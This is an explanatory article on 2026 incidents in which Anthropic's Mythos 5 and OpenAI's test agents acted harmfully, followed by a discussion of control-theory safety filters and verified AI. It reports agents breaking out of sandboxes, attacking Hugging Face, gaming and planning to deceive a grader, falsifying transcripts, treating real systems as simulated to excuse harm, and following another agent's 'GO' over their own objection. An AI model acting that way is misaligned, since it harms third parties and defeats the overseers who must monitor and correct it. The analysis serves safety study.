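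Anthropic now says this was a mistake, and later experiments suggest the same. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased) in scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning. A version trained from the same halfway point with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

Training may also have given the model its usual excuse, that its surroundings were simulated. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that a website was only simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The model was right that the websites were simulated, and most of its other training was artificial too, so it has some reason to guess that it is in a simulation when it is unsure. Such excuses became less common as training went on, though, so Anthropic doubts that the training consistently rewarded them.

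### Testing models that suspect a test

Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. None of its tests had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. After the incidents it built some that did. In one set, the only way to capture the flag lay outside the stated scope, and in another the model could finish ordinary programming work only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox:

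| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's two latest models at the time, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises. But on the capture-the-flag test they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than a point on a trend. The sandbox results improve more steadily. The absolute rates probably overstate the danger, because the program running the tests tried to provoke misbehaviour.

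Every model that did severe harm in the capture-the-flag test had first written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. This makes the test's harm rates hard to apply to real use. Suppose a model does harm in 40% of the situations it believes are fake, and never otherwise. If it recognises three quarters of the tests as fake, it will do harm in 30% of them. In ordinary use it might mistake only one real situation in 50 for a fake, which would make the rate 0.8%. But if its instructions wrongly state that it is in a simulation, as they did in these incidents, the rate could match or exceed the test's. To predict real behaviour, researchers would need to know how often the model will mistake real situations for fake ones.

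A model can also look safer than it is if it behaves well only because it suspects a test. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model often reasoned about being graded, sometimes without writing this down. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and recommended a deeper investigation of such awareness. It also suspected that some misbehaviour had gone undetected. Anthropic and AISI now disagree about whether newer models did better in replays of the AISI case because of their training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

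Anthropic expects such testing to get harder as models become more capable, partly because they may recognise a test and behave better during it. A laboratory test of a thermostat is more informative because a thermostat behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a living room.

### Would isolation have been enough?

A properly sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic agrees, and this is the simplest objection to all this analysis. A control engineer listing how an attack command could reach a real company would have quickly found the open connection, without any theory of what Claude was trying to do. Anthropic replies that isolation is only one of several layers of defence and that Claude should behave acceptably when the others fail. The AISI case strengthens this reply because the testers there needed the internet connection, as many useful agents do.

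Other sceptics think people are reading too much into models that did what a hacking exercise asks for. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they mustn't do on the internet, and that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. The stunt theory doesn't fit the four Claude incidents well, since the models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The point about instructions is stronger and probably accounts for much of what Opus 4.7 did, but it doesn't explain the differences between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, from the same point in the AISI transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*,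 quotes AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions across all the models tested on that task.

A model's false picture of its surroundings can also weaken monitoring. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, over the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's case, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in all three incidents the company studied in depth.

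Nearly all the detailed evidence on the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models, chose the experiments and relied on other language models to classify much of the output. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check that part of the evidence. It also gave METR access to staff and transcripts for an investigation that was to last at least eight weeks, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes. By early December, METR did not appear to have published any findings from that investigation. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covered how much AI speeds up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

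## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: planning around a check that did not exist

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox with no internet access. Roughly 1,200 of the agents being tested found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Much of this effort went into deceiving a nonexistent grader, which the agents expected to read the record of everything they had done.

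The Claude models mostly mistook real systems for part of an exercise. OpenAI's agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, but they were mistaken about the test itself.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which the company summarises in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning on behalf of the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research.

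### The tasks and the grader

The agents were working on a benchmark that Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, built from 898 real software flaws. Each task gives an agent a program and an input that triggers its flaw. The agent has to turn that input into a working attack and retrieve a flag, as in the capture-the-flag tests described earlier. In the paper's design, an AI judge also reads the record of the attempt and fails any agent that got the correct flag without using the specified flaw.

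Some of the tasks are impossible, because a flaw can make a program misbehave without giving an attacker anything useful. The benchmark's developers didn't intend to include impossible tasks, but Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs have this problem.

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its customer products to measure the models' full hacking ability.

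### From a correct answer to Hugging Face

The agents' reasoning led them to Hugging Face in six steps:

1. An agent concludes that it cannot solve its task in the intended way.
2. It looks for another way to get the flag, and finds that other agents are doing the same.
3. Within hours, the agents work out how to compute the correct flag for any task.
4. They read the ExploitGym paper and infer that a judge will check how they got the flag, so a computed flag will fail.
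5. They try to make a false success look real, which requires knowing how the judge works.
6. Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, or something else that reveals how the judge works, so they break in to look.

The fourth step was a reasonable inference, but wrong. OpenAI had warned in its instructions that any route other than the specified flaw would fail, and two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. In fact, OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting their computed answers on the first night.

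Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials the group could use | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
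| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives are hard to tell apart. Still, the labels change the explanation OpenAI (2026) first gave on 21 July, that the models had broken in to get test solutions. In August, OpenAI still described the search for solutions as a primary driver, but added that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

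The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. According to OpenAI, none of this improved the agents' scores.

### Why a correct answer did not stop them

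A simple calculation helps explain why an agent with the right answer would carry on for days. Suppose its record already shows that it cheated, and it puts the chance that a judge will read the record at p. If it submits now, it passes with probability 1 − p. If it works on the grader first, and has a chance q of finding a way to fool a judge, it passes with probability 1 − p + pq. With q at 10%, the results are:

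| Estimated chance of a judge | Submit now | Work on the grader, then submit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 5% | 95% | 95.5% |

Carrying on is better in every row, even for an agent that is almost sure there is no judge. The calculation ignores the risk of spoiling the attempt, which real agents did consider. One dropped an experiment on the grader after estimating a risk above 20% and a benefit below 5%. The calculation also includes no penalty for taking time or for breaking into other people's computers, and neither did the agents' score. Deducting two percentage points for carrying on would change the decision only in the last row.

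The agents also had no easy way to discover their mistake. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never learned whether a computed flag had passed.

Running the judge would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were already behaving as though it existed. Convincing them that there was no judge might well have prevented the attack, but then they could have submitted their computed flags, and OpenAI would have greatly overestimated its models' hacking ability. The heated-room planner didn't cheat because its model left out the sensor, whereas these agents' model included a nonexistent judge, which they planned to deceive.

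### Coordination among agents

An agent with an impossible task started the main message board on 8 July by posting a request for help. It had found that other agents installed software through the same internal service, and that it could leave messages there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours the number of agents had risen only to 76, and the largest increases came when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

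The board let plans outlast the agents that made them. An agent can normally plan only until its budget runs out. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their attempts. Some arranged for the board to receive information about the grading process that no agent working alone could have learned, because it arrived after they had submitted.

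Many of these volunteers had little to lose because they expected the judge to fail them anyway. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agent trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. The agents often collaborated clumsily, though. Some ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step.

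Agents could also drop their objections after a message from another agent. One agent had reasoned that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time of the attack quickly joined in.

A few agents refused to take part. Others kept to some limits while breaking the rest. For example, one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, although the agents would have sent the email through a system they had broken into. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that tried.

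### Impossible tasks and persistence

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The developers had estimated that 30 to 40% of tasks were impossible. The unsolved share may be lower because OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag, so models could "solve" some impossible tasks by a shortcut.

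An agent's chance of participating on the board could also rise with the difficulty of its task and the amount of reasoning it used. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can get, and participation rose with reasoning effort. An agent that runs for longer has more chances to come across the board, even if its tendency to break rules stays the same. But OpenAI also found that agents often turned to more forbidden methods as they went on, so greater exposure to the board and a growing tendency to break rules probably both contributed. Hägele and colleagues had found that errors become more erratic in longer attempts, whereas here hundreds of long-running agents went wrong in the same direction.

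### Habits from training

Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. It took control of the underlying system and changed the time, which was also rewarded.

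OpenAI found that during part of a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly often probed their surroundings in ways the task did not allow. Unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of exercises in which agents were allowed to collaborate. It measured these trends with monitors it had improved after the incident to detect such behaviour. Probing was correlated with rewards, but this does not establish how much of the July behaviour the rewards caused.

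The agents' instructions also mattered. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI ran them with the software and standing instructions it uses in its products. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, while the research tests used short, generic ones. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that OpenAI is confusing treating the symptoms with reducing the misalignment itself.

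A 100-fold drop in each agent's chance of starting an incident may also reduce the overall chance of one by much less than 100-fold. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of starting a message board like this one. At least one is almost certain to do so. If each agent's chance falls to 0.01%, the chance that at least one starts a board is still 86%, and the others may then follow.

### A shared service and missed warnings

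A control engineer could have found the weak point without knowing the agents' motives. OpenAI's safety case depended on agents being unable to communicate with each other or reach the internet. Every agent could write to and read from the package service, and the service could connect to the internet. Both constraints therefore depended on this one component, much as MCAS relied on a single sensor.

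OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the service. An engineer can plan for such flaws without predicting them by assuming that the service could fail completely and asking what else would keep the agents apart and offline.

The operators also lacked working feedback. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced a monitoring alarm to ExploitGym agents using the package service to communicate, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. In Leveson's terms, their process model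 was missing a critical fact, as the pilots' was on the 737 MAX.

OpenAI had blocked the route it knew about, but by just after midnight on 8 July the agents had reached the internet again by a different one. Fixing the specific fault was enough for MCAS because it could not look for a way around the fix. When agents can search, the constraint has to hold whatever they try, much as collision-avoidance engineers assume the other aircraft will make the most dangerous manoeuvre it can.

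Separate package stores with no route to the internet would have prevented both the board and the attack on Hugging Face. They would not have stopped individual agents from cheating inside their own sandboxes. Better feedback could have limited the damage. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Someone would still have had to act on the alert, which did not happen on 27 June. Under the new rule, when staff receive a severe alert, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

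### Getting the score by any route

An alignment researcher who looked at the training records might well have concluded that the model was seeking a passing score by any route that worked. The researcher could then have predicted that an agent with an impossible task would target the grader, without listing Hugging Face as a possible target. The same reasoning would not have revealed the shared service or how quickly hundreds of agents could organise through it.

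Some of the behaviour is also hard to explain as each agent pursuing only its own score. Such an agent would have had little reason to help agents with other tasks, but OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks altogether and were looking for access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That resembles the instrumental goals in Bostrom's argument, although the agents mostly sought this access to pass a test.

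Training agents to stop and report an impossible task would have removed most of the demand for the board. Suppose, in the calculation about the judge, that an agent earns 20% of full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If it thinks a judge is 90% likely, reporting beats working on the grader, which has an expected score of 19%. If a judge certainly exists, reporting is the best choice, because working on the grader earns 10% and submitting a computed flag earns nothing. But if the agent thinks there is probably no judge, submitting the flag is still better than reporting. The reward for stopping and the check on cheating therefore work much better together. OpenAI now plans more graders that assess how an agent did its task and reward it for identifying a broken task.

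Such training would have to be very reliable to replace isolation, because it takes only one agent to start a board and only one to find credentials for all the others. The agents that refused to join didn't protect Hugging Face, because they didn't stop the others or tell anyone at OpenAI.

### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.) Their remit excluded the causes in training, OpenAI's safeguards, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. The evidence on those subjects therefore comes from OpenAI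 itself.

They had about 1,300 transcripts, which they think cover just over 90% of the activity on the board. Most were far too long for people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

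The agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader rather than people. More skilful falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication. The researchers acknowledge that concern about discouraging future investigations affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

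### Warning shot or poor engineering

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice could have prevented it, and that describing it in terms of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look powerful. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also sees the incident as more of a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would prefer something like an NTSB crash report to stories about "agent civilizations".

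The record supports Khlaaf on prevention. OpenAI had several warnings, and proper isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do. But poor isolation explains how the agents could get out, not why hundreds of them used the opening to attack another company or why most had impossible tasks. Those facts matter for any agent that needs a shared service or internet connection to do its job, because its operators can't rely on isolation alone.

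OpenAI also describes the incident as an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The scale was unusual, but the behaviour was less rare, since agents had built message boards in May and June, and built several more in July after OpenAI erased the old one. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had generally tended to behave this way since at least May. There may also have been other cases outside the company. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, describes agents posting more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site.

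## Safety guarantees from control theory applied to planning systems

A safety filter is a simple controller that can override a planner. It checks only whether a safe course of action would remain after each step the planner proposes, so it doesn't need a list of everything that could go wrong. OpenAI, for example, could not have listed in advance every way its agents might leave their sandbox. A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows how the filter works.

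### A car that can always stop

A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 15 m/s (34 mph) and a braking rate of 6 m/s², that distance is 18.75 m. A half-second delay before braking adds 7.5 m, for a total of 26.25 m.

The car's state is its speed and its distance from the obstacle. The safe set contains every state from which full braking still prevents a collision. At 15 m/s, a car 30 m away is in the safe set and a car 15 m away is not. Engineers find the boundary by reachability analysis, working back from the collision to all the states that lead to it whatever the controller does. They often express the result as a safety value, the smallest margin the system will ever have from now on under the best possible control. For the car, this value is its distance from the obstacle minus its braking distance, v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is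 its deceleration under full braking. The state is safe if the value is zero or more.

A safety filter has a fallback, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action, and a rule for intervening. The car's fallback is full braking. Suppose that the monitor checks twice a second and that the car is 30 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s:

| Proposal for the next half second | Gap afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Filter's response |
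|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 22 m | 24.1 m | Brakes instead |
| Hold speed | 22.5 m | 18.75 m | Allows it |
| Hold speed again | 15 m | 18.75 m | Brakes instead |

In the last row, the car starts braking 22.5 m from the obstacle and stops 3.75 m short of it. The filter overrides any planner that commands the car to hold 15 m/s with less than 26.25 m to go, and otherwise does not intervene.

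### Why the planner's motives don't matter

Suppose the car starts in the safe set. Every half second, the filter allows an action only if it has checked that the car will still be in the safe set. Otherwise, it brakes. Braking also keeps the car in the set, because a car that could stop in time half a second ago can still do so after braking for that half second. Either way, the car is still safe at the next check, and the argument repeats. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove that this step holds for any fallback that ends in a permanently safe state in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*.

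The proof doesn't depend on the planner's goals or intelligence, so it applies equally to a planner whose goal is to crash and one that chooses at random. Searching more plans made overrated plans more likely for the self-driving car, but it doesn't help a planner get past an exact check, because every unsafe plan fails it. Bajcsy and Fisac prove a theorem of this kind for AI systems that interact with people, and it holds for any task policy and any fallback. A weak fallback only makes the filter intervene earlier. For example, if the car could brake at just 3 m/s², it would need 37.5 m to stop instead of 18.75 m.

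The guarantee does depend on several other things:

- **Known dynamics.** The engineer has to know how speed and braking change the gap.
- **Bounded disturbances.** On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car in the table would start braking at 22.5 m and hit the obstacle at 6.7 m/s.
- **A measurable definition of harm.** For the car, harm is a gap of zero.
- **A filter the planner cannot affect.** This includes the filter's sensors, its software and the brakes. If a filter for the heated room read the same sensor as the planner, warming that sensor would satisfy both.

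A safe fallback must also exist. Braking usually works for a car, but after the San Francisco collision, the safe choice between staying put and pulling over depended on whether someone was underneath the Cruise car.

Engineers can allow for worse conditions by widening the bounds, but this makes the filter more restrictive. A filter designed for someone stepping out 5 m ahead at any moment would limit the car to about 5.3 m/s, or 12 mph. The safe set also gets harder to compute as variables are added. With 100 possible values for each variable, a computer has to check 10,000 states for two variables and a trillion for six. For larger systems, engineers therefore often train neural networks to approximate the safety value, but the exact proof then no longer covers the filter.

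### The case for guarantees in AI

*Out of Control*, a 2025 position paper, argues that alignment needs formal control theory. Much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which makes it hard to compare methods or know whether they will work on the next model. Control theory would require researchers to state what they are controlling, what they can measure and how uncertain they are. Where they can't prove that a system is safe, they could still calculate a bound on the probability of failure. One of the paper's examples applies LQG control to model training. Doyle's counterexample is a reason to check the margins of any such design before trusting it.

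*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed proposal. It combines a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier has to show that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a bound on the probability of harm. In the braking example, the world model is the stopping equation with its limits, the specification rules out a collision, and the step-by-step argument is the proof a verifier would produce. This world model is separate from whatever the planner uses to plan, so people can inspect it even if they don't understand the planner.

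The proposal is partly a response to the weakness of testing. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that tests can't easily rule out the possibility that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently. Anthropic has since found this problem in its own models.

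"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales. World models range from level 0 (no world model) to level 5, where the safety requirement holds in every possible world. Level 1 is a black-box simulator, and level 3 consists of causal models that experts have fully audited. Specifications range from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least quantify how much remains unchecked after a finite time.

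Any safety guarantee is limited by the accuracy of the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 1,000, a 1,000-step plan is guaranteed only a 37% probability of being safe. Raising that to 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

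### ARIA changes its plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has put £59 million into this idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. One strand of the programme would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results in areas such as energy and clinical trials.

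In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple says the agency cancelled the training strand shortly before applications closed because ordinary commercial progress would probably supply the skills it had planned to pay for. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. ARIA put the strand's £18 million into the tools, dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, and moved its applications towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of releasing AI than general-purpose chat, but progress had disproved the idea that companies might not make high-risk models openly available.

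In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now wants fleets of AI agents to produce software and control systems with machine-checked proofs. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA has a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each verified system.

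The new plan is mostly to verify what AI agents make, whereas the gatekeeper would have checked what they do. This is less ambitious, but it could strengthen one of the assumptions behind safety filters. OpenAI's agents got out through unknown flaws in a package service, and a service proven never to forward requests to the internet would have been much harder to get past. There is good evidence that such software can resist attack. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood expert attackers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people aboard.

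AI has also reduced the work needed to produce proofs. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify key guarantees of the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks. They found no new weaknesses. When the researchers gave the system older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass verification. The project covered parts of the protocol, not the whole Signal app, and built on earlier verification by Signal's foundation.

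### Filters for language-model agents

Bajcsy and Fisac propose filtering the agent's actions directly. They distinguish people's values, which an AI system should try to serve as well as it can, from their critical needs, which it must never violate. The filter protects only the critical needs. As in aircraft collision avoidance, it calculates its safety value for the worst permitted human behaviour and the AI's best response to it.

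Their theorem guarantees only that the AI's internal state never enters the set of states the AI itself assesses as possible failures. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 described a security firm's real systems as simulated. A filter that relied on the AI's own assessment could have satisfied the theorem throughout the attack, because under that assessment nobody was being harmed. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a world model used as an evaluator provides weaker evidence when it shares data and representations with the system it evaluates.

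Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built such a filter in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025). They trained a small language model on the outcomes of simulated actions to recognise danger early and propose a way to avoid it. In one test, models steered a simulated car around obstacles using only a written description of the scene. The trained model failed in 18.8% of runs and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in 59.4%, while a controller that had the true positions failed in 13.2%. Newer models may do much better than GPT-5 did.

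These results show that a filter can learn useful foresight from text, but 18.8% is far from a guarantee. The filter also recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. In other tests, a language model simulated a driver who received advice from the filter. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% for an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% for one who listened only to urgent advice, even though the researchers had given the filter the correct action to recommend. The proof requires that the filter can override, so it doesn't cover a filter that can only advise.

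Pandya and colleagues object to guardrails that only refuse, because a car agent that refuses to steer may crash. In their simulation, a guardrail that stopped everything had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the run before the collision. But stopping is safe for many software agents. If OpenAI had halted its agent on 8 July, the agent could not have attacked Hugging Face.

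### What a learned filter has to refuse

Mootz and colleagues studied safety filters whose world model leaves out the difference between a safe action and an unsafe one, using a task in which a ball has to get past a block. If the model merges two situations that differ only in where the block is, the filter must treat a given push the same way in both. It can then refuse a push that is dangerous in one situation only by also refusing it in the other, where it is safe.

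They group similar situations and actions into cells to measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse. If 30 of 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, any filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded unsafe action must also block at least those 30. In their navigation test, a separate network trained only on safety labels had less of this overlap than two designs that relied on the planner's own representation, and its filter let the planner reach the most goals. So an independent filter can block fewer safe actions as well as be harder to mislead, though it cannot recover anything the camera failed to capture.

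Mootz and colleagues also use conformal calibration to limit how often the filter accepts an unsafe action. The designer scores a set of known unsafe actions and picks a threshold that nearly all the scores exceed. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 unsafe examples, and a limit of one in a million would require 999,999, far more than anyone could collect for most serious accidents.

The limit also assumes that new unsafe actions resemble the old ones, which fails if the planner searches for ways past the filter. If each unsafe action independently has a 1% chance of getting through, a planner that can try 100 different ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. With the exact filter for the car, safety didn't depend on the planner's goals or ability, but it does when the filter makes mistakes.

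### Software and people have no stopping equation

Small changes in software can have large effects, and no equation predicts how a company's staff will react to an email. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a guardrail's world model must cover people's social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, since AI can do harm in all of them. Worden also wants this model to use conventional software or symbolic AI, because nobody can form the workable theory of a large neural network needed to extend its test results to new cases. Both demands seem hard to meet together soon, because the best available models of human behaviour are neural networks, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of people may be impossible to make interpretable.

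One conservative approach is for the world model to list everything a person might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and for the verifier to check the plan against the whole list. This works well on a road, where a pedestrian's top speed limits what they can do. In an office, a person who reads a message from the system could respond in many more ways, including by wiring money to a stranger. A verifier that accounts for every possible response will approve almost no messages, and leaving some responses out would void the safety guarantee.

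Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can challenge them. This is an advantage over a test result, whose assumptions often go unstated. But writing the model down doesn't make it accurate enough to support a guarantee.

The case for safety guarantees is more convincing in narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that provably reject anyone without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes a project that aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Power companies have avoided the type of AI used in the project because nobody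 could guarantee that it was safe. A grid is a much better candidate for such guarantees than a general office assistant because engineers already know how to measure its physical limits.

### Writing down harm

Harmful advice is harder to define than a collision because the harm depends on who receives the advice and what they do next. Planners can exploit a measurable proxy for harmful advice, so Dalrymple and colleagues warn that more capable planners need more accurate specifications.

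The problem remains even when the verifier is perfect. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and an AI agent could supply a valid proof. Dalrymple argues in the ARIA interview that proofs are much harder to game than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Proofs do rule out programs that pass the tests and fail on other inputs, but they can't add a requirement that someone forgot. Ammann accepts that, as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions that people have to check.

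Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for a definition of harm: rules set by society, common sense, what a user tells the system, and what the system infers from a user's behaviour. In their examples, GPT-4 recognised that a metal bowl in a microwave was dangerous, which suggests that a language model can supply some of the common sense. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a safety filter for robots that takes its constraints in ordinary language, so a user can change them without retraining the filter. This makes rules easier to state, but the filter's protection depends on a neural network interpreting the words correctly.

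Proponents also suggest defining harm for the whole system. Nobody can define exactly what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian, but "the car hits no one" is clear enough to check. The equivalent for OpenAI's tests would have been "no agent sends data outside the sandbox", which can be checked without defining a cyberattack or judging the agents' goals.

### When the planner knows more than the verifier

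A verifier can be less capable than the system it checks. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of code can check each step of one, so people can safely accept a proof from a planner they don't trust, even if it reasons better than they do.

The guarantee does not cover a planner that has better information than the verifier. OpenAI's agents found flaws in the package service that the operators' description left out. A verifier using that description would have proved that the agents could not reach the internet. The car's controls are known in advance, but an agent exploring a computer network may discover an action that nobody included in the description.

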